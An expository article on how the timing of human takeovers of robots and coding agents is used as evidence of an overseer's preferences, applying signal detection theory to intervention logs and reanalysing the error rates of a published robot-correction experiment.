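# What the timing of human takeovers reveals and conceals about an overseer's preferences

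## Takeovers as evidence: what is recorded and what is usually concluded

People who supervise an automated machine can usually take control of it at any moment, and engineers who build learning machines use these takeovers as evidence of what the supervisor wants. Suppose a robot arm has to put a peg into the left of two holes. It moves well for six seconds, then drifts towards the right-hand hole for four seconds before its supervisor grabs it, guides the peg into the left hole and lets go. Engineers would usually conclude that the supervisor objected to what the arm was doing just before the grab and accepted everything earlier.

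The person in this example is the *overseer*, someone who watches a machine act and can take control from it. The arm chooses its movements by a *policy*, a rule that gives the next action for whatever the machine observes. In current robots, this rule is usually a neural network. Many learning methods also fit a *value function*, which assigns each situation a number for how well things are expected to go from there. The number should be high while the peg is on course for the left hole and fall from the sixth second. Engineers want these numbers to follow the overseer's *preference*, meaning how the overseer would rank the machine's possible behaviours given a clear view of them and time to judge.

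Engineers can observe an overseer's *takeovers* and *silences*, but nobody can observe a preference directly. A takeover here is any act by the overseer that stops, corrects or replaces the machine's behaviour (research papers mostly write "intervention"). A silence is a stretch of machine behaviour during which the overseer did not take over.

Takeovers are attractive as training data because they take little effort to collect. The main alternative requires a person to review a recorded run and label the right action for each moment. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate that a 30-second robot-arm task with 20 control steps a second needs 600 labels per run, and they note that people often get such labels wrong. An overseer who takes over supplies corrections only where they see a need, and does so by carrying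 out the task.

### Forms of takeover

An emergency stop, the bluntest form of takeover, halts the arm without offering an alternative, so engineers learn when the overseer acted but not what the overseer wanted instead. The overseer may have wanted the arm to go to the other hole, or just to approach the same one more slowly.

With a physical correction the overseer pushes or steers the machine while it moves, and the resulting motion may be partly the machine's own. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, put this into a formula for their simulated users:

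a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user

Here a is the action the robot carries out, a_robot is what the robot would have done, a_user is what the user would have chosen, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the correction. At α = 1 the user has full control. At α = 0.3 the recorded "correction" is 70% the robot's own action, so anyone who treats it as the user's preference is mostly attributing the robot's choice to the user. Some designers want this mixing. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends human and machine control throughout instead of switching between them.

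When a person takes the controls, their action replaces the machine's. In the driving experiments in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human expert regained control of a test car by turning a steering wheel and handed it back by pressing a button. Mandlekar and colleagues let people take over remotely. The overseer watches a simulated robot arm on a video stream and can tap a phone to pause it, or hold down a button and move the phone to move the arm.

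A software agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps on a computer, and its user can interrupt it partway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions that programmers agreed to share. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Most objections to a coding agent therefore come after the work is over, and their timing reveals little about which step caused them.

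### What a takeover log holds and what it lacks

The basic log is a table with one row per control step. Each row records the state (what the sensors registered), the action the machine carried out, and a mark for who was in control, which Mandlekar and colleagues store as a yes-or-no label. The time of the takeover is the row where the mark changes, the correction is the run of human rows after it, and silence is every run of machine rows. At 20 steps a second, the peg episode gives 200 machine rows and then a block of human ones. The drift began at about row 121, which has the same mark as the other machine rows.

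Pathak and Krishna also record who made each correction and what action the robot would have taken at that moment, and they save a copy of the policy before each round of training. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), recommends that engineers also record what triggered the takeover and how the episode ended. It also advises separating withdrawals made for safety from demonstrations of how to recover the task, because the two teach different things.

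Even a careful log normally records when the person took over but not the *onset*, the moment the behaviour became objectionable. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that offers a partial substitute. It keeps the last five seconds of the robot's state in memory. Before taking over, the operator picks a point in that window, and the robot returns to it. The correction then starts before the error has grown, and the chosen point is close to a human estimate of the onset.

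The overseer's attention is also missing. A machine row looks the same whether the overseer was studying the arm or reading a message.

The reason for a takeover is hard to collect even when a company asks for it. In late April 2026, Tesla began requiring drivers who take over from its Full Self-Driving system to give a reason. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*, the prompt stays on the screen until the driver chooses Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note, and several drivers admit to tapping any option to get rid of it.

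Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions of coding agents by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying conversations, so these shares depend on the model's judgement. They still show that a record marked only "interrupted" can cover many different reasons. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents entirely on interruptions in which the user adds to a request, revises it or withdraws part of it.

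The last gap is the *counterfactual outcome*, what would have happened had the overseer not taken over. Perhaps the arm would have swung back to the left hole in the eleventh second, but after the takeover nobody can find out. Simulation can answer some questions of this sort. Pathak and Krishna rerun a robot's entire training history with one scripted user absent and every other random event unchanged. But as they point out, a real operator cannot ask the remaining users to repeat weeks of corrections.

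### How learners use the log

A learning algorithm can copy the human's corrective actions. It can also mark the machine's behaviour just before a takeover as bad. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats each takeover as negative feedback. A third option is to mark behaviour as good when no one takes over. *HELP* (2026), a system for training large numbers of robots, labels what the robot observed at the instant of a takeover command as a case where takeover was needed, and takes its examples of takeover not being needed from ordinary autonomous running. Many systems combine these uses.

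The choice of which moments to mark affects when a detector fires. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two detectors meant to tell a robot when it needs correcting. The one trained on moments during human corrections never fired in ten new runs of the robot on its own, while the one trained on the robot-controlled moments just before corrections fired in all ten. Behaviour before a takeover evidently gives some indication that one is coming, but not enough to predict most takeovers. In a marker-insertion task, the second detector caught 17 of 36 takeovers that the researchers had held back for testing.

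In human-gated learning, the overseer alone decides when control changes hands. The method took its present form with HG-DAgger. Its predecessor, DAgger, used a weighted coin toss at every step to choose between human and machine. Kelly and colleagues instead let the expert take control when the expert judged it necessary and decide when to give it back, and they trained the policy only on the expert's own actions. Gao and colleagues now list human-gated takeover as one of three ways to get an expert's help during a run, alongside algorithms that request labels and robots that request assistance. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the method across several robots at once and drops the first moments of each takeover from the training data.

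HG-DAgger throws away the machine's rows. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, set out to use them as well, and their method shows most plainly how a takeover becomes a statement about preference. The learner fits a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score does the work of a value function with the sign reversed, so a high number is bad. A fixed threshold B separates acceptable from unacceptable, and the log supplies three constraints:

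- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the early part of the machine's run, which the overseer left alone
- Q(s, a) > B for the last part of the run before the takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a the overseer took during the correction and every alternative a′

The log does not record when the drift began, so the designer has to decide how long "the last part" of a run is. If it is one fifth of the run, the learner marks the last two seconds of the peg episode as bad and the first eight as good enough, including two seconds of drift. Two fifths would put the boundary exactly where the drift began, but the designer cannot get that figure from the log.

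### The usual inference

All of these methods need some account of why the overseer acted when they did. Spencer and colleagues state theirs openly. The expert regards a certain set of situations and actions as good enough, stays out while the machine remains inside that set, and takes over as soon as it leaves. Pathak and Krishna program the same rule into their simulated users, who take control at the first moment the robot does something they dislike. Written out in full for a human overseer, the reasoning has five premises:

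1. The overseer was watching.
2. They could tell bad behaviour from good.
3. They acted as soon as the behaviour became bad.
4. Their preference alone fixed the point at which they acted.
5. They would not have acted otherwise.

Therefore, behaviour just before a takeover is dispreferred, and behaviour met with silence is acceptable.

The conclusion treats silence as approval and a takeover as disapproval. The first inference requires knowing that bad behaviour would have brought a takeover, which follows from the first four premises. The second requires knowing that acceptable behaviour would not have brought one. This follows from the fifth premise together with the second and fourth, since an overseer who mistakes good behaviour for bad, or who acts on something besides their preference, may also step in without cause. The third premise then places the fault in the moments just before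 the takeover.

Kelly and colleagues compress both directions into one line of notation. They call the states the expert considers safe the permitted set, P, and define a gating function g, which decides who is in control:

g(x) = 1 if the state x lies outside P, and g(x) = 0 if it lies inside

The human has control when g is 1 and the machine when g is 0. Under this definition, a takeover happens exactly when the expert considers the state unsafe, so the record of takeovers identifies P exactly over the states the machine has visited. According to a footnote, the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger. This restriction amounts to requiring the second and third premises.

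Teegavarapu and colleagues define the gating function more generally, as a probability between 0 and 1 that may depend on recent history as well as the present state. If g is 0.6 in some situation, the overseer takes over there six times in ten, so one instance without a takeover proves very little. The five premises justify moving from this general function to the all-or-nothing one.

Each of the five premises can fail while the other four hold, as variations on the peg episode show. The first fails if an overseer who sees well and reacts quickly was looking at another robot when the drift began. The second fails if the overseer was watching throughout, but from an angle that made the two holes hard to tell apart. The third fails if they recognised the drift at once but needed three seconds to reach the arm. The fourth fails if they let the arm drift further than they liked because their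 manager had complained about stoppages. The fifth fails if they took over an arm that was working correctly because the shift had ended. In all five cases, the log contains a block of machine rows followed by a block of human rows.

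## Hits, misses and false alarms: seeing trouble versus being ready to act

One overseer may miss a fault because they cannot tell the two holes apart, while another sees it but lets the arm drift because a manager complained about stoppages. Both can leave identical logs. Signal detection theory separates the ability to see a fault from the readiness to act on it. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in the early 1950s for yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying people who oversee AI.

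### Evidence, cut-offs and four outcomes

Suppose a number, x, measures how wrong a run looks to an overseer. The same behaviour can produce different values of x. A drift towards the wrong hole is easier to see from some angles than from others, and a good run can look bad for a moment because the arm wobbles. Over many good runs, the values of x would form a bell curve. Bad runs would form another bell curve with a higher average.

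In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same standard deviation, which is a measure of their width. About 68% of the values in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two.

The curves usually overlap, so some good runs look worse than some bad ones and no rule for acting avoids every error. The overseer can only pick a cut-off and take over when x exceeds it. Each run then ends in one of four ways:

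| | Overseer takes over | Overseer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would have failed | Hit | Miss |
| Machine would have succeeded | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of bad runs in which the overseer took over, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good runs in which they did. Both are shares of a row in the table, so the false-alarm rate differs from the share of takeovers that turned out to be needless, which is a share of a column.

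Someone also has to decide which runs count as bad. Langer and colleagues point out that this is fairly simple for inaccurate outputs, but that studying how well people detect unfair ones requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Similarly, an overseer may stop a robot arm for passing too close to a glass, even though it would have reached the correct hole. The stop is a false alarm if runs are judged by task success, but a hit if they are judged by the overseer's preference.

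### Calculating sensitivity and the criterion

The theory describes an overseer with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the overseer can tell bad behaviour from acceptable behaviour. It is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to act, and a negative c means they act on weak evidence.

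The hit and false-alarm rates are enough to calculate both numbers, even though nobody can observe the curves. The calculation uses a function, z(p), which gives the point on a bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the average. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

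Put the average of the good runs at 0 and the average of the bad runs at d′, and let the overseer take over whenever x is above some value k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the good curve above k, and the hit rate is the share of the bad curve above k. It follows that

z(false-alarm rate) = −k
z(hit rate) = d′ − k

Subtracting the upper line from the lower removes k:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

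The halfway point between the curves is d′/2, so the criterion is k − d′/2. Adding the two lines and multiplying by −½ gives exactly that:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An overseer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If the same person became more reluctant to interrupt and raised the cut-off by one standard deviation, the hit rate would fall to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 2%. Their d′ would still be about 2, but c would rise to 1.

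The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when an overseer has seen only a few bad runs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults before dividing. Someone who catches all 25 of 25 faults then has a hit rate of 25.5/26, or 98%. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate.

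### Why the takeover rate is not enough

A log shows how often the overseer took over, and that figure mixes three things. If b is the *base rate*, the share of runs in which the machine would fail without help, then

takeover rate = b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate

This is one equation with three unknowns. Even someone who knows the base rate still has two unknowns left. Imagine three overseers who each watch 100 runs, 25 of them bad, and who each take over 33 times:

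| Overseer | Hits (of 25) | False alarms (of 75) | Takeovers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 12 | 33 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 13 | 20 | 33 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| C | 24 | 9 | 33 | 2.9 | −0.3 |

B can barely tell good runs from bad, and most of B's takeovers are unnecessary. C catches nearly all the bad runs. A learner that treats each takeover as a statement of preference would give all three logs the same weight.

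The takeover rate can also change while the overseer stays the same. If A moves to a worse machine that fails in 75 of 100 runs, A will take over about 67 times, with 63 hits and 4 false alarms. The number of takeovers has doubled, but d′ and c are unchanged.

Counting hits without false alarms does not solve the problem either, because someone who grabs the arm in every run has a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes the same point about tests of checking, which reward suspicion if they score only the errors that people catch. It recommends placing true but surprising statements next to the errors and marking candidates down for changing them. An engineer studying takeovers likewise needs runs that would have gone well without a takeover, and a way to identify them.

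### Choosing a time window

Signal detection experiments in the laboratory have separate trials, each with one stimulus and one answer. Overseeing a robot doesn't divide into trials this way, so the hit rate depends on how a trial and a hit are defined. In the peg episode, the log has 200 machine rows for the ten seconds before the takeover, and the drift began at about row 121. If every row is a trial, the overseer let about 79 bad rows pass before acting, and the hit rate is close to 1%. If the whole run is one trial, the hit rate is 100%. If a hit means taking over within two seconds of the drift's onset, the overseer missed, because they took four.

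The false-alarm rate depends on the window at least as much. Suppose an overseer catches 84% of faults and makes one needless takeover in ten minutes of fault-free running. One-minute windows give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10, a d′ of 2.3 and a c of +0.1. For the same behaviour, one-second windows give a rate of 1 in 600, a d′ of 3.9 and a c of +1.0. Reports of d′ for continuous supervision therefore need to state the window, and comparisons between overseers need to use the same window for both.

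The overseer's evidence changes during the window too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a process in which people notice and interpret cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. Two seconds into a drift, the curves for good and bad runs may overlap almost completely, and by the fourth second they may be far apart. A single d′ for the whole run averages over this change. It also hides the tradeoff every overseer faces between waiting for better evidence and leaving enough time to act on it.

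### What moves each number

Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the criterion, which they call response bias. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes Langer and Baum, describe in more detail what an overseer needs, and some of their conditions concern cues. A cue is little use if the system hides it, shows it late or scatters it over several screens. People also overlook available cues when the interface is poor, the display is too brief or they have had too little training. These problems mostly lower sensitivity (d′).

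Other conditions on the list affect how much evidence a person wants before acting. They include prior beliefs about the machine, how serious an error seems, how burdensome stepping in seems, tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. These mostly move c, and some have little to do with how the overseer wants the machine to behave. For example, an operator who has to fill in a form after every stoppage will let more drift pass than one who does not.

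The list also includes having the authority and means to intervene, which neither d′ nor c is meant to measure. The log of an overseer who lacked either would show no interventions, and the formulas, with the correction for zero rates, would return a d′ near 0 and a very high c. Those values would wrongly suggest that the overseer couldn't detect trouble and was reluctant to act.

People who watch for rare events usually catch fewer of them as time passes. According to Gyles (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, researchers have attributed this decline to shifts in response bias, losses of sensitivity and lapses of attention. A falling hit rate is consistent with all three explanations.

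An AI recommendation can change c without significantly changing d′. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. People working alone were reluctant to answer yes, with a c of about 1.2. A plain recommendation lowered c by about 0.2, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by about 0.3. The exploration tools made no significant difference to c. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the change in c.

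In the same experiment, knowledge of the task predicted a person's d′ but had no effect on their c. For systems that learn from experts, this means that expertise improves the ability to see a fault but doesn't guarantee a neutral cut-off. The experiment is limited as evidence about takeovers because its participants were judging word puzzles, not supervising a machine. Each of them also completed only 20 trials, so individual estimates of d′ and c are rough.

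*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that is closer to oversight. In it, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. The accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly, but only 52% of their final answers in the last block were correct, because they had changed correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

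Participants' skill at classifying heart sounds therefore poorly predicted whether they would overrule the AI. A higher criterion is only one possible explanation. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, so its answer was itself evidence, and participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

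### An experiment in which the outcome was known

To calculate d′ and c for takeovers, a researcher has to know how each run would have ended without one. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) knew this because they had scripted the robot. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour. The experimenters told them to interrupt and guide the arm whenever and however they saw fit.

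Each participant worked with either a good robot, which planned to succeed in 75% of trials, or a poor one, which planned to succeed in 25%. In half of the planned failures the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half for a spot near the correct hole. The researchers also varied how easily people could read the motion. Predictable motion took the short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an onlooker could guess the goal early, and illegible motion set off towards holes other than the goal. Ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of robot and motion.

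Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that their pay would rise with the number of successful placements. In fact, the robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum. The supposed pay scheme matters for the criterion because participants thought a missed failure would lower their pay, while a needless correction would only take effort.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the good robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They expected people to distrust the poor robot, and so to correct it needlessly. The published results are the reverse. People missed 11.3% of the poor robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the good robot's. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of the poor robot's planned successes and 9.8% of the good robot's. The readability of the motion made no significant difference to either rate.

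They also corrected the good robot earlier. With legible motion, the average correction came 13.6 seconds into the movement for the good robot and 14.8 seconds for the poor one. With predictable motion, the times were 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. The gap looks larger as a share of the path, since people stopped the good robot with 14–16% of its planned path left and the poor robot with 4–5% left. Wang and colleagues report no such difference for illegible motion.

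Wang and colleagues propose that people hold a good robot to high expectations and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. In signal detection terms, this is a claim about the criterion. They do not calculate d′ or c, but putting their average rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about −0.31 for the good robot, and about 3.3 and +0.42 for the poor one. On these figures, people saw faults about equally well in both robots but had a lower criterion for stepping in with the good one.

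The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and treats each group as if it were one person. The second assumption is doubtful because the needless-correction rate for the good robot averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, which suggests that a few people probably made most of the needless corrections. The direction of the shift is also odd. Someone who expects three failures in every four trials should need less evidence to step in, other things being equal, but these overseers seem to have wanted more.

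### A conflict among the published rates

A more serious problem is that the published rates contradict one another. Wang and colleagues also report that planned failures made up 4.1% of uncorrected trials for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. Each person with the poor robot faced 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. Missing 11.3% of the failures means about 5.4 misses per person, and at most 16 successes could have been left uncorrected. About a quarter of the uncorrected trials should then have been failures, six times the published share. Differences between people cannot explain the gap, because even the most favourable spread of misses leaves the average share above 8%.

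The number of corrections does not match the published rates either. An appendix to the paper lists 1,411 corrected trials for the poor robot and 539 for the good one, out of 1,920 each, but the rates imply about 1,287 and 608.

Swapped labels would explain nearly all of this. The figures published as the share of failures that people missed would really be the share of uncorrected trials that were failures, and vice versa. The share of good trials that people corrected would likewise be swapped with the share of corrections that were needless. The true miss rates would then be 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and the needless-correction rates, calculated from the counts of corrected trials, would be about 6.3% and 6.5%.

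| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels as published** | | |
| Missed failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Needless corrections | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| d′ | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| c | +0.42 | −0.31 |
| **Labels exchanged** | | |
| Missed failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Needless corrections | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| d′ | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| c | −0.10 | +0.02 |

Under the exchanged rates, 59 of the poor robot's 509 uncorrected trials would be failures, or 11.6%, close to the published 11.3%. For the good robot, 34 of 1,381 would be failures, or 2.5%, against a published 2.8%. Needless corrections would make up 2.1% of all corrections to the poor robot, against a published 2.0%. Only the good robot's share of needless corrections matches poorly, at 17% when all its corrections are pooled and 9.8% in the paper. A few people who corrected almost everything could produce that gap, because they count for more in a pooled total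 than in an average over people.

If the labels are exchanged, the large shift in criterion disappears. Periods without a takeover contained more failures for the poor robot mainly because it failed more often overall. This is a base-rate effect, so we can learn little from it about the people watching. The remaining difference, more misses for the good robot, is what Wang and colleagues originally predicted. It is fragile, since it was no longer significant once they left out each person's first four trials.

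The timing result does not depend on these labels, and it is now the better evidence that people treated the two robots differently, but it also has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues compared all 1,950 corrections, including the needless ones, which made up a larger share of the corrections to the good robot. If people tend to make needless corrections early, the good robot's average would be earlier even if people reacted to real faults at the same point with both robots. The statistical tests also treat every correction as independent, although each person made dozens, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the strength of the result.

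They advise engineers to give less weight to what a poor robot did before a correction and more to the correction itself. If people do let a poor robot almost finish before stepping in, much of its objectionable movement happens early in the run, and a method like that of Spencer and colleagues marks that part as good enough.

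## From the point of acting to the preference behind it

In signal detection theory, the point at which an overseer acts is called the criterion. A rational overseer would choose it based partly on how bad each kind of error is, which is a matter of preference, and partly on how often they expect the machine to fail, which is a belief. The usual inference assumes that preference alone determines the criterion.

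### The cut-off with the lowest expected cost

Suppose an overseer has seen some evidence, x, and must either take over or stay silent. The cost of a miss, C_miss, is how much worse it is to leave a bad run alone than to take it over. The cost of a false alarm, C_FA, is how much worse it is to take over a good run than to leave it alone. Silence is a mistake only if the run is bad, and a takeover is a mistake only if the run is fine, so the overseer should take over when

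P(bad | x) × C_miss > P(fine | x) × C_FA

P(bad | x) is the probability that the run is bad, given the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, splits the odds into two parts:

P(bad | x) / P(fine | x) = [P(bad) / P(fine)] × [f(x | bad) / f(x | fine)]

The first part is the odds of failure before the overseer has seen anything. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the height of the bell curve for bad runs at x divided by the height of the curve for good runs. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging shows that the overseer should take over when the likelihood ratio exceeds

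β* = [P(fine) / P(bad)] × [C_FA / C_miss]

β* is higher when the machine rarely fails or when a false alarm has serious consequences, and lower when a miss does.

The hit and false-alarm rates give the β that an overseer actually uses. With the two curves centred on 0 and d′ as before, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off k is

β = exp(−(k − d′)²/2) / exp(−k²/2) = exp(d′(k − d′/2))

The criterion c is k − d′/2, so β = exp(d′c). If the overseer behaves optimally, β equals β*, and the costs follow:

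C_FA / C_miss = exp(d′c) × [P(bad) / P(fine)]

The last factor is the overseer's own belief about how often the machine fails, which may differ from the true base rate and does not appear in a takeover log. Overseer A, who had a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, has a β of 1. The same behaviour is consistent with very different preferences:

| Share of runs A expects to fail | What A's criterion implies |
|---|---|
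| 10% | A miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm |
| 25% | A miss costs 3 times as much |
| 50% | The two cost the same |
| 75% | A false alarm costs 3 times as much as a miss |

The calculation therefore assumes that the analyst knows what the overseer believes and that the overseer acts optimally on those beliefs. Such assumptions are also common outside the study of takeovers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from behaviour, and both traditions assume that people maximise an expected reward given their beliefs.

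### Equal preferences, unequal skill

Two overseers with the same costs and the same beliefs should still use different criteria if one sees faults better than the other. Solving β* = exp(d′c) for c gives an optimal criterion of ln(β*)/d′. Take a machine that fails in 20% of runs and two overseers who both regard a miss as 8 times as costly as a false alarm, so that β* is 0.5:

| | Sharp-eyed overseer | Weak-eyed overseer |
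|---|---|---|
| d′ | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Optimal c | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Hit rate | 96% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 58% |
| Share of runs taken over | 27% | 64% |

The overseer with weaker eyesight takes over more than twice as often as the other and still misses more faults. An engineer who treated frequent takeovers as a sign of high standards would conclude that this overseer was stricter, even though both overseers want exactly the same thing.

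*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) documents this pattern among radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their hospitals distributed cases almost at random, so the radiologists saw comparable patients. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in their readiness to diagnose it. In the paper's model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The model also suggests that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a needless diagnosis, which makes a low threshold sensible for the less skilled.

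A much smaller study of six examiners fits the same account. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* reports how well they told malignant from benign growths in a salivary gland. The two examiners with the lowest sensitivity, 0.97 and 0.83, were the only two with a negative criterion.

The radiologist study could separate skill from preference because different radiologists received comparable cases and because missed pneumonias tended to be discovered later. Takeover logs usually lack both features. An engineer could supply comparable cases by showing the same recorded runs to several overseers.

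### The Yale experiment read as a record of preferences

Wang and colleagues at Yale had participants supervise either a good robot or a poor one, and gave both groups the same instructions and the same supposed bonus. The costs implied by the two groups' criteria should therefore be similar. The table applies the formula to the participants' error rates, both as published and with their labels swapped. It assumes participants believed the robots failed at their true rates of 25% and 75%.

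| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels as published** | | |
| β | 0.37 | 3.9 |
| Implied costs | A miss costs 8 times a false alarm | A false alarm costs 12 times a miss |
| **Labels exchanged** | | |
| β | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Implied costs | A miss costs 2.8 times a false alarm | A false alarm costs 2.1 times a miss |

By the published labels, the two groups differ about 95-fold in how they weigh one error against the other. Two groups of 30 people from the same university community would not plausibly differ that much. The result for the poor robot is also odd, since only misses threatened the supposed bonus. The figures are imprecise because they rest on about 13 missed failures with the good robot and about 10 needless corrections with the poor one, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap. The more likely mistake is treating β as a direct measure of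 preference.

Mistaken beliefs about how often the robots failed are a possible but unlikely explanation for the published rates. If participants considered both errors equally bad, they would have had to believe that the good robot failed in 73% of trials and the poor one in 20%. This is almost exactly the reverse of the truth, and participants watched the robots throughout. Wang and colleagues also still found the gap in the published rates in the last 32 of the 64 trials, by which point participants had seen plenty of evidence.

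Effort is a better candidate. Someone supervising the poor robot had to push the arm in about three trials out of four, and may have come to resent it. Because every takeover requires effort, it makes a false alarm worse and a hit less valuable. If effort were the only drawback of a takeover, the published rates would imply that the effort of one correction offset 11% of the value of a successful placement with the good robot and 92% with the poor one. The difference is in the expected direction, but its size is hard to believe. Tiredness should also have produced more misses later in the session, but Wang and colleagues found fewer in the second half.

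Their own explanation is that people expect more of a good robot. If that is right, the same misplaced shape would bother people more when a competent robot misplaced it. The overseer's standard would then depend on the machine's reputation, and an engineer could not apply a preference learned from one robot to a better one.

With the labels exchanged, the implied costs differ much less, by only about sixfold. A simpler explanation for this difference is that people adjusted β in the right direction but not nearly enough. The odds of a good run were 3 to 1 for one robot and 1 to 3 for the other, so people with the same costs in both groups should have used a β nine times as high for the good robot. Their β was only 1.5 times as high.

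### People adjust too little

Laboratory evidence shows the same sluggishness. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors and judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Of the items, 40% were defective. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. An automatic classifier also showed a red or green light. A red light makes a defect more probable, so an optimal inspector needs less evidence from the rectangle to reject an item after a red light than after a green one. The theory gives the best distance, in standard deviations, between the cut-offs for rejecting an item under the two lights.

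| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Best distance between cut-offs | Average distance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

In three of the four conditions the students shifted too little. The shortfall was largest for students who saw poorly and had an accurate classifier. They reached a combined d′ of 2.0, but obeying the light every time would have given them 2.3. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

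An analyst who assumed that these students decided optimally would wrongly conclude from the second condition that their priorities changed nearly sevenfold whenever the light changed colour, although the points never changed. The two cut-offs should have been 3.9 apart but were 2.0 apart. With a d′ of 1, the 1.9 shortfall corresponds to a factor of exp(1.9), or nearly 7, in the cost ratio. This is close to the sixfold difference that remains in the Yale data after exchanging the labels, and the Yale participants had no light to tell them when to adjust.

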